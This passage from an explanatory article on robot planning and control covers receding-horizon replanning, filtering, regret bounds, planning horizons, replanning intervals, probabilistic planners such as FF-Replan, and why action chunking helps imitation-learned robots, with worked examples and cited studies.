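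The safety margin therefore has to be in the plan from the start. At 4 centimetres from the edge, the risk over twenty steps is below 0.1%. Receding-horizon control is well suited to this because the search can exclude any sequence that comes too close to the edge. But if the planner predicts no disturbances, its search won't favour sequences that leave a margin, so the designers have to add one.

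The trailer example assumed a perfect sensor. With a poor one, reacting to each reading can be worse than doing nothing. Suppose a = 0.5, so that half of any error disappears by itself at each step, and the sensor error has a variance of 2. If the controller treats each reading as exact, it cancels the real error but adds half of the sensor error, and the variance of the state is 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5. If it does nothing, the variance is 1/(1 − 0.25) = 1.33.

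The solution is to filter the readings, which means combining each one with a prediction in proportion to their reliability. The best-known method for linear systems is the Kalman filter. It computes

estimate = prediction + g × (reading − prediction)

where g is close to 1 for an accurate sensor and close to 0 for a poor one. In this example the best value is g = 0.37. The controller has always just aimed for zero, so the prediction is zero and the estimate is 37% of the reading. Acting on this estimate brings the variance down to 1.19.

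| Controller | Variance at a = 0.5 | Variance at a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 1.33 | Grows without limit |
| Reacts to each raw reading | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Reacts to the filtered estimate | 1.19 | 2.3 |
| Has a perfect sensor | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In an unstable system, even a poor sensor is far better than none. But a filter averages out only errors that vary, so it doesn't remove the constant error from a twisted camera.

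### Can replanning do worse than keeping to the original plan?

The planner in the trailer example assumed there would be no bumps and still chose the best possible action each time. This is a special property of linear systems with quadratic costs. In such systems, random disturbances raise the expected cost but don't change which action is best.

The same holds in some systems when the controller has only an estimate of the state. The best action is then the one that would be best if the estimate were correct, a principle called certainty equivalence. *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems* (Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) generalises the principle and bounds how much an agent can lose by following it in other systems.

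*On the Feedback Law in Stochastic Optimal Nonlinear Control* (2020) analyses replanning in nonlinear systems with small disturbances. The controller plans the rest of the task as if there were no randomness, executes the beginning of the plan, observes the state, and plans again for the shorter remainder. The resulting behaviour differs from the true optimum by an amount of order ε⁴, where ε measures the size of the disturbances, so halving the disturbances reduces the gap by a factor of about sixteen. This approximation is of little use for large disturbances.

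In general, planning as if nothing random will happen carries no guarantee. According to *Introduction to Approximate DP and Model Predictive Control* (2009), a set of lecture notes, it can even do worse than the best fixed plan that never uses an observation. Suppose the delivery robot can take a shortcut along the stairwell in 10 steps or a detour in 20. On the shortcut, it has a 2% chance of skidding over the edge, which counts as 1,000 extra steps. The average disturbance is zero, so a planner that considers only the average predicts a safe trip and takes the shortcut. The expected total is 10 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 30 steps. A fixed plan that accounts for the risk takes the detour, for a total of 20. Replanning during the trip doesn't help, because the planner keeps predicting a safe trip until the robot falls.

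A more careful method, which the lecture notes call open-loop feedback control, is guaranteed to have an expected cost no higher than that of the best fixed plan. At each step, the agent works out how likely each possible state is, given everything it has observed. It then finds the fixed sequence of actions with the lowest expected cost over all possible disturbances, executes the first action, observes, and repeats. The lecture notes take this guarantee from an earlier textbook by Bertsekas.

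Replanning can't raise the expected cost above that of the best fixed plan if the probabilities are correct, the search is exact, and the plans reach to the end of the task. The agent's first action is the same as in the best fixed plan. After the next observation, it could carry on with the old plan, and it switches only if another sequence has a lower expected cost given the new information. The same argument applies at every later step.

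The guarantee also holds only on average. On a particular trip, the robot might switch to a route that looked better but turned out worse. The lecture notes describe the result as not very exciting, because a fixed plan is often a very poor standard of comparison when there are disturbances.

Open-loop feedback control uses each new observation when it arrives but plans as if there will be no more, so it can miss policies that depend on what the robot will observe later. Suppose a 10-step route leads through a door that is locked half the time, and the robot can see whether it is locked only after 5 steps. Another route takes 30 steps. Going to check the door first is a good policy, because it takes 10 steps if the door is open and 5 + 5 + 30 = 40 if it is locked, or 25 on average. But a fixed sequence of actions can't include "if the door is locked, turn back". A fixed sequence that goes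 through the door fails half the time, so the planner picks the 30-step route and the robot never sees whether the door is locked.

Rawlings and McAllister recount that in 1988, engineers at Shell tried to make a controller more robust by choosing the sequence of actions with the best outcome under the worst possible disturbances. It was no more robust than an ordinary controller. A few years later, the control theorist David Mayne explained that robustness requires searching over policies instead of fixed sequences. A search over all policies is usually too large, so designers restrict it to policies with a few adjustable numbers. For example, they can search jointly over planned paths and how strongly to correct any departure from them.

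### Comparison with perfect foresight

A controller that knows every future disturbance from the start is a much higher standard of comparison than a fixed plan. Dynamic regret is the extra cost relative to that controller, and two papers show how it depends on H and T. Both analyze controllers that replan at every step, and both use k for the number of steps predicted, which is H here.

Yu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *The Power of Predictions in Online Control*, studied linear systems with quadratic costs in which the controller receives exact predictions of the next H disturbances. A car with a map of the road ahead is roughly in this position. They proved that the regret of receding-horizon control is at most of order

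λ²ᴴT + 1

where λ is a number below 1 that depends on the system. For a fixed H, the extra cost grows in proportion to the length of the task, not exponentially. Each further step of foresight reduces the first term by the same factor. If H grows with the logarithm of T, the regret stays below a constant, however long the task is.

The reason is that distant disturbances have little influence on the best current action. In the trailer example with a = 1.1, suppose the controller now minimizes the sum of the squared angle and the squared steering over time. The formula of Yu and colleagues implies that a 1-degree bump that is about to occur changes the best current steering by 0.64 degrees. The same bump five steps later changes it by only 0.006 degrees, because the controller will have five more chances to prepare for it.

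In this example the influence is multiplied by λ = 0.40 at each step. The term λ²ᴴT therefore falls to 1 at about H = 5 for a task of 10,000 steps, and between H = 7 and H = 8 for a task of a million steps. A task 100 times as long requires only two or three more steps of foresight.

The bound has the same form if an adversary chooses the disturbances to do as much harm as possible within fixed limits. Yu and colleagues also showed that for some systems no method can do substantially better with the same predictions. In a simulation where a controller had to follow a figure-eight path for 200 steps under random disturbances, regret fell exponentially as the number of predicted steps increased.

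Receding-horizon control does not always make the best use of predictions. Yu and colleagues give an example in which the disturbance is the same at every step but could point in either direction. An optimal policy needs only the first prediction, because all later disturbances are identical. The standard procedure assumes that all disturbances beyond its horizon are zero, and this error keeps hurting its performance. A controller that carried its estimate of the disturbance forward would avoid this.

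*Perturbation-based Regret Analysis of Predictive Control in Linear Time Varying Systems* (Lin, Hu et al., 2021) extends the analysis to more general costs and to linear systems that change over time. One of its examples is an electricity grid whose response to disturbances changes with the share of renewable power. The paper compares the best plan before and after a small change in the problem. If the disturbance at step i changes, the plan's state at step j changes by at most a constant times λ^|i−j|, where λ is less than 1. The effect of a change in the starting state fades in the same way.

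This gives a regret of order λᴴT, provided H is long enough for the controller to steer the system wherever it needs to go. Lin and colleagues also proved that the state stays within limits set by the largest disturbance, while the effect of the starting state dies away. Their result explains why cutting a plan off after H steps does little harm. A wrong assumption about the end of the plan strongly affects the last few actions but hardly affects the first, which is the only one the controller executes.

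Both papers assume that predictions are exact and that there are no hard limits on states or actions. But a learned model's predictions are not exact, and a robot beside a stairwell has a hard limit on where it can go. The bounds show that looking only a few steps ahead need not make performance much worse, but not how much a wrong prediction would.

### Planning with learned models

Most of the evidence that replanning helps when predictions are wrong comes from experiments. Recht describes 2012 work by Tassa, Erez and Todorov on simulated walking robots, in which a receding-horizon controller kept a humanoid upright even with a poorly specified model. Its gait was less polished than one produced by a long computation in advance, but it looked considerably better than the gaits that popular reinforcement learning methods typically produced.

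In these simulations people supplied the model. An agent that learns its model from data has the added problem that the search favours action sequences whose results the model overestimates. PETS, which Chua, Calandra and colleagues introduced in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018), counters this with several neural networks trained on different samples of the same data. Their predictions tend to be similar in familiar situations and to differ in unfamiliar ones. PETS scores each action sequence by its average result across many simulated runs that use different networks, so a sequence whose result only one network overestimates loses most of its advantage. PETS then executes the first action of the best sequence and replans.

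On a simulated running robot called the half-cheetah, PETS matched the final performance of two leading methods that use no model, Soft Actor-Critic and Proximal Policy Optimization. It needed about an eighth as much experience as the first and less than a hundredth as much as the second. A learned model can therefore save a great deal of data, but these results don't separate the contribution of replanning from that of the networks, since the other two methods also chose each action from the latest observation.

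Newer systems, usually called world models, learn from video. V-JEPA 2, which Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta presented in 2025, trained first on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot arm recordings. For each task, it receives a picture of the goal, such as a cup in a new place. The planner searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted result resembles the picture, has the arm execute the first one, takes a new image and searches again. Robot arms in two laboratories picked up and placed objects this way without any training data from those laboratories.

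Planning each action took about 16 seconds, which is acceptable for a cup on a table but too slow for a trailer about to jackknife. The results also depended on the camera's position, because the model had to infer from the image which way the arm would move. As with the twisted camera, taking a new image at every step doesn't correct this problem. For longer tasks, a sequence of intermediate pictures helped keep each plan short.

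## How far ahead should an agent plan, and how often should it replan?

V-JEPA 2 took about 16 seconds to plan each action. A controller that slow can't plan far ahead or replan often. Even with a fast controller, a longer planning horizon H or a shorter replanning interval k is worthwhile only if the benefit justifies the extra computation.

### Choosing the planning horizon

A short plan leaves out late consequences. Suppose the delivery robot can take either of two corridors, and its map shows that the shorter one ends at a locked door 30 steps away. With H = 20, no plan reaches the door, so the planner picks the shorter corridor and abandons it only after 10 steps. With H = 40, the planner would pick the other corridor from the start.

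Longer plans take more computation. If the robot has 5 possible actions at each step, there are 3,125 possible plans for H = 5, about 10 million for H = 10 and about 95 trillion for H = 20. Practical planners skip most of these, but they also slow down as plans get longer.

*RHH-LGP* (Braun, Ortiz-Haro and colleagues, 2021) plans tasks of up to 50 actions for snake-like robots that climb stairs and carry objects. The planner first finds a complete sequence of high-level actions, such as stepping onto the next stair, then works out detailed movements for only the next 3 to 10 actions. An optimiser that handles all the movements at once needs more iterations and often gets stuck on movements the robot can't perform. The shorter horizon and quick geometric checks that rule out impossible actions together reduced planning time by an order of magnitude.

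A long plan also depends on distant predictions, which are usually the least accurate. A good terminal value V, the estimate of what remains after the plan ends, lets the planner avoid them. Suppose each step of delay multiplies the worth of a reward by 0.9, so that V counts with a weight of 0.9ᴴ. If V is wrong by up to 10 points, and each planned step adds another 0.2 points of model error, the total error is at most

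10 × 0.9ᴴ + 0.2H

The error is smallest, about 5 points, at a horizon of H = 16 steps. It is 6.9 points at H = 5 and 6.4 at H = 30. If V is wrong by at most 2.5 points, the best horizon falls to 3 steps and the error to 2.4 points.

The horizon can also change during a task. *Adaptive Online Planning for Continual Lifelong Learning* (Lu, Mordatch and Abbeel, 2019) describes an agent that learns several estimates of V. The agent plans further ahead when these estimates disagree strongly or don't match the result of a longer plan. Otherwise it relies on V, which saves computation.

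One test used a simulated hopping robot whose target speed changed without notice. An ordinary receding-horizon controller matched each new speed closely but kept falling over, because it considered only rewards in the near future. It averaged −0.30 points per step, compared with 0.48 for the adaptive agent and 0.57 for POLO, a planner that always uses a learned V. V made no real difference on a simulated humanoid in unchanging conditions, where POLO averaged 1.86 and the ordinary controller 1.88. All the planners had a perfect model of the current conditions, so these results are little help in deciding how far ahead to plan with a poor one.

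### Keeping an acceptable plan available

A short horizon can also lead a controller into a state from which every plan violates a constraint. Suppose a robot has to drive to the edge of a loading platform 2 metres away without going over. The distance it moves per step can change by at most 10 centimetres from one step to the next. The planner looks two steps ahead and picks the plan that takes the robot farthest without passing the edge.

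After four steps the robot has covered 1 metre and is moving at 40 centimetres per step. The best plan is now two steps of 50 centimetres, which breaks no rule because it ends exactly at the edge. But after the first of these steps the edge is 50 centimetres away, and even with the hardest braking the robot will cover 40 + 30 = 70 centimetres in the next two. The robot replanned at every step, so a smaller k couldn't have kept it from going over the edge.

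The remedy is a terminal constraint, a condition on a plan's final state. Here, every plan must end with the robot stopped.

| Planner | Speed at each step (cm) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| H = 2, no terminal constraint | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | No acceptable plan remains |
| H = 2, plan ends at a standstill | 10 at every step | Reaches the edge in 20 steps |
| H = 5, plan ends at a standstill | 10, 20, 30, 40, 40, 30, 20, 10 | Reaches the edge in 8 steps |

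The constraint guarantees that an acceptable plan always exists if there was one at the start, a property called recursive feasibility. When the robot executes the first action of an acceptable plan, the remaining actions still bring it to a standstill before the edge, and it can stay there for one more step. The rest of the old plan plus "stay put" is therefore an acceptable new plan, and the same argument applies at every later step. In this example, a longer horizon lets the robot drive faster but doesn't make it safer.

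Scokaert, Rawlings and colleagues (2000), in *Constrained model predictive control*, survey the conditions under which such controllers are stable. The usual conditions replace the standstill with any set of states in which a simple fallback controller can keep the system indefinitely without breaking a rule. They also require that, whenever the fallback controller acts,

V(next state) ≤ V(current state) − cost of the step

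The agent can then form a new plan by adding one fallback action to the rest of the old plan. This plan's predicted cost is at most the old plan's cost minus the cost of the step just taken. The best new plan is at least as good, so the predicted cost keeps falling until the system reaches its goal. *Model Predictive Control* (Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl, 2020) gives a textbook treatment.

These guarantees depend on the model being right. If the robot skids on the platform, following the rest of its old plan may no longer stop it in time, so it needs a safety margin here, as it did beside the stairwell. The terminal constraint also helps when the planner is late, because the robot can carry on with its last plan, which ends at a standstill.

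### Choosing the replanning interval

Suppose each new plan costs c, in the same units as the robot's squared error. Right after a plan, the variance of the error is 1, and it grows by 1 with each further step. Its average over k steps is (k + 1)/2. The cost of planning, spread over the same steps, is c/k, so the average cost per step is

c/k + (k + 1)/2

This is lowest at k = √(2c). For c = 8, the best interval is 4 steps.

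| k | Planning | Error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 9.0 |

The replanning interval doesn't have to be exact, since one twice or half as long as the best raises the loss by only 22%. The best interval grows with the square root of the resources each plan takes, so it doubles only when a plan takes four times as much.

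The best interval also depends on whether the system amplifies or corrects errors. For c = 8, it is 3 steps if errors grow by 10% per step by themselves, as with the reversing trailer, and 6 if they shrink by 10% per step. Waiting too long is also more harmful when errors grow. If the agent replans every 10 steps (k = 10), the trailer's average loss is 11.8, compared with 6.3 for a system that neither amplifies nor corrects errors.

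The discussion so far has assumed that a new plan is available immediately, but a real robot usually keeps moving while it plans. If planning takes three steps, the new plan has to start from where the robot will be three steps later. Fickert, Gavran and colleagues, in *Choosing the Initial State for Online Replanning*, explain that most systems allow a fixed time for planning. The robot passes the starting point before the plan is ready if that time is too short, and follows an outdated plan longer than necessary if it is too long.

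One replanning method searches from several points along the old plan at once. It favours the point with the earliest expected finish, counting the time still needed for planning. On adapted problems from a planning competition, agents using this method reached their goals sooner than agents that set aside a fixed time for planning or tried to predict the planning time in advance.

### Replanning when observations depart from predictions

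A fixed schedule makes the agent replan even when everything is going as predicted. In event-triggered replanning, the agent compares each observation with the prediction and replans only when the difference exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the robot's sideways error changes by 1 centimetre to the left or right at each step, with equal probability. Its variance then grows by 1 per step, as before. If the robot replans whenever it is 2 centimetres off its line, it replans every 4 steps on average. This is as often as on the best fixed schedule, but the average squared error is 1.5 instead of 2.5, because the robot never replans when it is already on its line. For c = 8, a threshold of 3 centimetres is better still. The robot then replans every 9 steps on average, and the total cost is 3.2, compared with 4.5 for the best fixed schedule.

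This saving requires an observation at every step, whereas a robot on a schedule with k = 4 could switch its camera off for three of every four steps. The threshold must also be well above the sensor's noise, or the robot will replan in response to errors that don't exist.

An event trigger can also miss opportunities. If someone unlocks the door at the end of the short corridor while the robot is on the long route, the robot's position still matches the plan, so it doesn't replan. Designers can guard against this by combining the two rules, so that the robot replans when it departs from its prediction, and after 20 steps at the latest.

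### How firmly should an agent stick to its plan?

Many prediction errors do not affect the rest of the plan. In 1972 Fikes, Hart and Nilsson described a way to detect the ones that do, for a robot that used the STRIPS planning program. Their triangle tables list the conditions under which a plan would still succeed from each step onwards. After each action, the robot finds the latest step whose conditions all hold and continues from there.

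For example, the delivery robot's plan might be to open a door, drive through it and put the parcel on a desk. If a colleague has already opened the door, the conditions for driving through hold, so the robot skips the first step. If the door then swings shut, those conditions no longer hold, so the robot returns to the first step and opens the door. Neither event requires a new plan. If the robot drops the parcel, no step's conditions hold and it has to replan.

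Dean, Kaelbling and colleagues, in *Planning Under Time Constraints in Stochastic Domains*, point out that execution errors often lead to situations the planner never considered, and that replanning is often too slow when time is short. Their planner chooses an action for each state the agent is likely to encounter, and covers more states as time allows. If the agent reaches a state the plan doesn't cover, it falls back on simple default actions until it has a new plan.

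In 1991 Kinny and Georgeff measured how the value of commitment depends on the environment. They used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where holes appear and an agent scores points by reaching them before they disappear. The grid keeps changing while the agent plans. Bold agents carried out each plan to the end before reconsidering (k = H), and cautious agents reconsidered after every step (k = 1). The experiments varied how fast the grid changed and how long planning took.

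Bold agents did better when the grid changed slowly, because cautious agents spent much of their time replanning for holes that were still there. Cautious agents did better when the grid changed quickly, because they soon gave up on holes that had disappeared and noticed new ones nearby. Replanning in response to selected events, such as the disappearance of the agent's target hole, also helped. Ideally, an agent would replan only when doing so would change its plan, but it usually can't know this without doing the planning.

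### Switching between equally good plans

Replanning at every step can also make an agent dither, switching between plans so often that it finishes none of them. Suppose the robot stands midway between two doorways, each 10 steps away, and may use either. At each step it estimates the lengths of both routes, each with a standard deviation of 5 steps, and heads for the doorway that seems closer. After one step to the left, the doorways are 9 and 11 steps away, but there is still a 39% chance that the right-hand one seems closer and the robot turns round.

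Dithering can continue forever if the planner's objective doesn't favor arriving sooner. Suppose the robot earns the same reward whenever it arrives, and both doorways are well within its planning horizon. Stepping right before heading left is then as good as heading left immediately, so even with perfect estimates the robot can step back and forth indefinitely, never reaching a doorway although every plan leads to one. A small penalty per step prevents this.

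The usual remedy for dithering caused by noisy estimates is a switching cost, a penalty that the planner adds to any plan that departs from the current one. A penalty of 10 steps reduces the chance that the robot turns round after its first step from 39% to 4.5%. But the robot will then usually ignore real improvements of less than 10 steps. It will almost certainly still switch if a trolley blocks the left doorway and adds 30 steps to the route.

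Some switching costs are real. A new production schedule may require moving people and materials, which could be one reason practitioners dislike schedule changes. The plan's total cost should include these costs even if the estimates are perfect.

### Traps that the agent could have avoided

A planner that used event-triggered replanning unexpectedly won the 2004 International Probabilistic Planning Competition, where actions had random outcomes and most of the other entrants reasoned explicitly about probabilities. The winner, FF-Replan (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007), plans all the way to the goal as if each action's outcome were certain. It follows the plan until an unexpected state occurs, then plans again from there.

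The 2004 version kept only the most likely outcome of each action. A later version treated every possible outcome as a separate action, as if the planner could choose which outcome occurred. In an unofficial test on the 2006 competition problems, this later version had a higher success rate than that year's winner in eight of nine domains.

FF-Replan did best where surprises were easy to repair. In one domain, a robot hand building a tower sometimes drops a block on the table, and the planner has the hand pick it up again. But on the 2006 version of this task, FF-Replan needed an average of 73 actions, while a competitor that solved every problem needed 37. Jiménez, Coles and Smith observed that plans that ignore probabilities can be so fragile that the agent has to replan too often.

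Its results were much worse where a surprise could end the task. In one 2004 problem, a car has to reach a destination and has a 15% chance of a flat tyre on each move. Some places have spare tyres, and the car can carry one. The shortest route takes nine moves and passes no spares, so the chance of success is 0.85⁹, or about 23%. A longer route that collects spares raises this to about 57%.

Both versions of FF-Replan reached the destination in 7 of 30 trials. The planner mGPT, which takes the probabilities into account, reached it in 16. FF-Replan's plans never include getting a flat tyre, so collecting a spare serves no purpose in them. If the tyre then goes flat with no spare in the car, replanning cannot help. FF-Replan already plans as far as the goal and replans after every unexpected outcome, so neither a longer H nor a smaller k would help.

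Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, worked out when this kind of planner does worse than one that uses the probabilities. *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018) summarises their conditions. The problem must offer more than one path to the goal, and the agent's choices must affect which path it follows. There must also be a dead end, a state from which the goal can't be reached, that the agent can make less likely by choosing a different action. Both actions must leave some chance of success.

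Their simplest example is a person stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. The person can call for help, and someone will certainly put the ladder back. Climbing down without it is quicker but carries a 40% chance of a fatal fall. A planner that considers only the most likely outcome of each action treats the climb as safe and chooses it. A planner that assumes it can choose the outcome of each action does the same.

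Another translation gives each outcome a cost of −ln p, where p is its probability, so the path with the lowest total cost is the most probable one. Climbing then has a cost of −ln 0.6 = 0.51 and calling for help has a cost of 0, so the planner calls for help. But the method evaluates each path separately. Suppose one action has a 60% chance of reaching the goal and is otherwise fatal, while another leads with equal probability to one of two places from which the goal is certain. The second action always succeeds, but each of its paths has a probability of only 50%, so the planner chooses the first.

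One of the two remedies Yoon, Fern and Givan suggested is hindsight optimisation. The planner draws many random futures, finds the best plan for each as if it knew that future in advance, and picks the most common first action. This version would still fail in the roof example, because climbing works in 60% of the futures and is quicker in all of those, so it would be the most common first action. To avoid this, the planner has to evaluate both actions in every future, which gives climbing a 60% success rate and calling for help 100%. Yoon, Ruml and colleagues, in *Improving Determinization in Hindsight for On-line Probabilistic Planning*, describe planning in hindsight as effective in many domains but say it takes a great deal of computation.

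The other remedy, policy rollout, simulates each available action many times with its real probabilities, lets FF-Replan choose all later actions, and selects the action with the best average result. On the roof, the simulated falls would lower the average for climbing before the person tried it. A prototype did significantly better than FF-Replan alone on a task in which blocks can explode and destroy what they stand on. But rollout looks only one action ahead with the real probabilities, so it can miss a precaution that helps only if FF-Replan later makes use of it.

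## Why do robots trained by imitation often do better when they replan less often?

Two methods from 2023, ACT and Diffusion Policy, popularized action chunking for robots that learn by copying demonstrations. The robot executes k predicted actions before it looks again. The same policy on the same task often succeeds more with k = 6 or 8 than with k = 1. By contrast, for an agent that plans with a model, frequent replanning takes computing time and can cause dithering, but otherwise it rarely hurts.

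Success typically rises with k at first and then falls. It falls because the robot can't react between replans if a part slips. The rise is harder to explain because, as Zeng and colleagues point out, the best robots in reinforcement learning and model predictive control replan as fast as they can.

On a physical robot, a larger k provides actions to execute while the policy computes the next chunk. It can also reduce jerks by making chunk changes less frequent, since two chunks computed at different moments may fit together badly. But the rise also appears in simulators that pause while the policy computes, so something else must contribute.

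### Too much feedback from a flawed policy

Zhang and colleagues look for the answer in control theory. A system is incrementally stable if two copies of it that start in different states but receive the same actions converge. Let dₜ be the distance between the copies after t steps, and let eᵢ be the difference between the actions they receive at step i, if there is any. The exponential version of the definition requires

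dₜ ≤ C(ρᵗd₀ + ρᵗ⁻¹e₀ + ρᵗ⁻²e₁ + … + eₜ₋₁)

for some ρ between 0 and 1 and some C of at least 1. An early difference therefore fades, although C allows it to grow for a while first. A robot arm often has this property because a fast low-level controller pulls it towards whatever position the policy commands. If something nudges the arm, it still ends up at the commanded position.

A learned policy can destabilise such a system. In the earlier example, a robot's distance x from its line shrank to 0.9x per step without steering, but the learned policy added 0.2x, so the distance grew to 1.1x instead. This feedback is harmful because a larger error produces a larger wrong response. As with the noisy sensor, the robot would do better to react less.

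Now suppose the policy outputs a chunk of commands. It observes x and commands 0.2x for the first step, then makes each later command 10% smaller because it predicts that the robot is returning to its line. The commands still steer the robot the wrong way, but within a chunk they no longer grow with the error. After k steps, the robot's distance from the line is 0.9ᵏ(1 + 0.2k/0.9) times what it was at the start of the chunk.

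| k | Change in distance over one chunk | Distance after 100 steps, starting from 1 mm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 1.10 | 14 m |
| 5 | × 1.25 | 8 cm |
| 10 | × 1.12 | 3 mm |
| 20 | × 0.66 | 0.1 mm |

When k is 13 or more, every chunk ends closer to the line than it began. The policy is as wrong as before, but each chunk lasts long enough for the system's own stability to outweigh the policy's errors.

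Zhang and colleagues proved a general version of this. They assume, as in the example, that the system is stable without feedback and that the policy is stable in its own predictions. If the chunks are long enough, the error in use is then at most a constant times the error on the expert's data, and that constant doesn't depend on the task length T. This removes the exponential growth in error that can affect imitation with continuous actions. The chunks needn't be very long, because the required length grows only with the logarithm of the system's constants. The protection depends on how many actions the robot executes from each chunk, so predicting a long chunk and executing only its first action doesn't provide it.

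One test of the idea used Tool Hang, a simulated task that requires precise insertion. The expert was itself a learned policy with full knowledge of the state, no randomness and no memory, a setup meant to rule out other explanations. A learner trained on 100 of its demonstrations still succeeded far more often when it executed several actions before replanning. The length of the predicted sequence made less difference.

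Chunking can do great harm if the system isn't stable on its own. Zhang and colleagues found that executing chunks without using new observations was disastrous on the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot. For such systems, they propose randomly disturbing the expert's actions during some demonstrations while recording the actions the expert intended, so that the data include recoveries from small deviations. On the half-cheetah, this worked about as well as DAgger, which needs repeated sessions with the expert.

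### Demonstrators with a memory

Zeng and colleagues argue that chunking mainly makes up for missing memory. Most imitation policies receive only the latest one or two images, whereas a person demonstrating a task remembers what they have just done. Human experts are therefore never quite Markovian, or memoryless, because their choice of action doesn't depend only on the current observation.

Suppose a demonstrator pauses for ten steps to check a part's alignment and then moves on. The ten images look the same, but nine are followed by waiting and one by moving. A policy that reproduces these frequencies has a 10% chance of moving on at each step, so it waits ten steps on average but has a 4% chance of waiting more than thirty. A policy that always picks the most common action would wait forever. Zeng and colleagues found that when a robot repeated a movement once, it was likely to repeat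 it many times. If the policy plans a long enough chunk of actions just before the pause, the robot reproduces the whole pause and then continues.

The experiments used four simulated tasks: screwing a leg into a table, pushing a T-shaped block into place, inserting a gear and doing kitchen chores. Each policy received two images and predicted 15 actions, and k ranged from 1 to 15. With human demonstrations, success rose and then fell as k increased on every task. The researchers then replaced the people with memoryless demonstrators, which were scripted programs on three tasks and a policy trained by reinforcement learning on the fourth. The best k became 1 on all four tasks, and success fell almost steadily as k increased.

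A script's movements are more regular than a person's, so the two differ in more than memory. A further test on the table-leg task addresses much of this objection. The researchers kept the script but added hidden behaviors, such as waiting for up to 16 steps or repeating an alignment movement a predetermined number of times. With these additions, an intermediate k was again best.

The robots' failures also fit the explanation. With a small k, the robot hovered over the table leg and kept aligning its gripper without closing it. In the kitchen, it set off towards one object, turned towards another and dealt with neither. The policy lacks a record of what it was already doing, which is a different problem from the noisy estimates that can make a planner dither in a similar way.

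If compounding error were the main reason to use a large k, reducing it should make small values of k more attractive. Zeng and colleagues tried this on the table-leg task in two ways, the first of which was to collect more data. With 100 demonstrations from the memoryless script, the best k was 4, which supports the compounding-error explanation. The preference for k = 4 had disappeared at 200 demonstrations, and going from 200 to 1,000 changed the results only slightly.

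The other test used HG-DAgger, a version of DAgger in which the expert takes over when the robot starts to go wrong. Three rounds of 40 corrections each shifted the preference slightly towards small k for the policy that had learned from the memoryless script, but not noticeably for the one that had learned from the script with hidden habits. The corrections contained the same hidden habits and may have reinforced the confusion, so the second result is weaker evidence than it looks.

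### Giving the policy a longer memory

A more direct remedy is to give the policy more past images. With 200 human demonstrations of the table-leg task, the best k was 6 for a policy that received 2 images, and 1 or 2 for policies that received 16 or 20. The best k also fell with more images in the other three simulated tasks. But in one of the two simulators used for the T-shaped block, the extra images also made the robot less successful overall.

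A policy with a long memory needs more data because it has to learn from many more possible inputs. With 200 demonstrations from the script with hidden habits, long-memory policies still did poorly for k below 4. With 1,000 demonstrations, policies with 12 to 20 images and k below 4 had the highest success rate, 93.2%. The best policy with two images reached 90.6%, at k = 6. That difference is 13 successes in 500 trials and could be due to chance, so the evidence for a shift in the best k is stronger than the evidence for a higher peak.

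Two tests on real robots support the same conclusion. One robot had to shake a single pill out of a bottle, and the other had to slide a slip of paper into a bag barely larger than the slip.

| Policy receives | k | Pill task | Paper task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 images | 2 | 50% | 60% |
| 2 images | 8 | 75% | 80% |
| 8 images | 2 | 90% | 85% |
| 8 images | 8 | 60% | 55% |

Each figure comes from 20 attempts, so any one could easily be off by 15 points, but the pattern is the same in both tasks. With 12 images and k = 2, success fell to 75% on both, probably because learning from the extra images required more data than the robots had.

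### Acting on an old observation

Another common explanation is that a robot that executes k actions at a time has fewer opportunities to go wrong, because it makes T/k decisions instead of T. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) tested this with delayed policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an image from several steps ago. A delayed policy makes as many decisions as an ordinary policy with k = 1, so it should do no better than that policy if chunking helps by reducing the number of decisions.

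On Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, policies that chose every action from the latest image succeeded in 68.9% of attempts. Chunking raised this to 89.2%, and a fixed delay raised it to 94.0%.

An old image can be more useful than a new one because human actions lag behind what people see. In the Libero recordings, a policy predicted a person's action best from an image taken 10 steps, or about half a second, earlier. Old images also help with pauses. In one task, the demonstrator reaches a drawer handle, waits for several steps and then pulls. The latest image can't show how long the wait has lasted, but an image from before the wait makes the next action much easier to predict.

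An older state has also had less time to accumulate error, so it is more likely to resemble the training data. Lazzati and colleagues proved that, in the worst case for a class of smooth systems, error grows as 2ᵀ with k = 1. With chunks of k steps, or a delay of k steps, the bound is proportional to

(k + 1)^(T/k)

For T = 100, the bound is about 26 billion when k = 10 and about 10³⁰ when k = 1. We can't learn anything useful about a real robot from either number, but the bound is the same for delays as for chunks.

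A fixed delay is not always enough. Transport and Tool Hang in the table are two of the harder tasks from Robomimic, another set of simulated tasks.

| Task | Latest image, k = 1 | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Transport | 3.3% | 12.6% | 7.9% | 12.1% |
| Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

Lazzati and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to an implicit ensemble, a set of predictors whose errors partly cancel when combined. A policy that predicts 20 actions at a time learns to predict the same action from the current image, from the previous one, and so on back to the image 19 steps earlier. It therefore contains 20 predictors, each with a different delay between image and action. The robot uses them in turn as it executes a chunk.

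The random delay in the last column tests this idea. At each step, the robot picks a random delay and takes the action that the policy predicted from the image captured that much earlier. The success rate is close to chunking's in all three rows, even though the robot never commits to a sequence of actions. On a real robot arm, with 50 attempts at each of three tasks, random delays matched or exceeded chunking. A fixed delay beat k = 1 but generally did worse than chunking.

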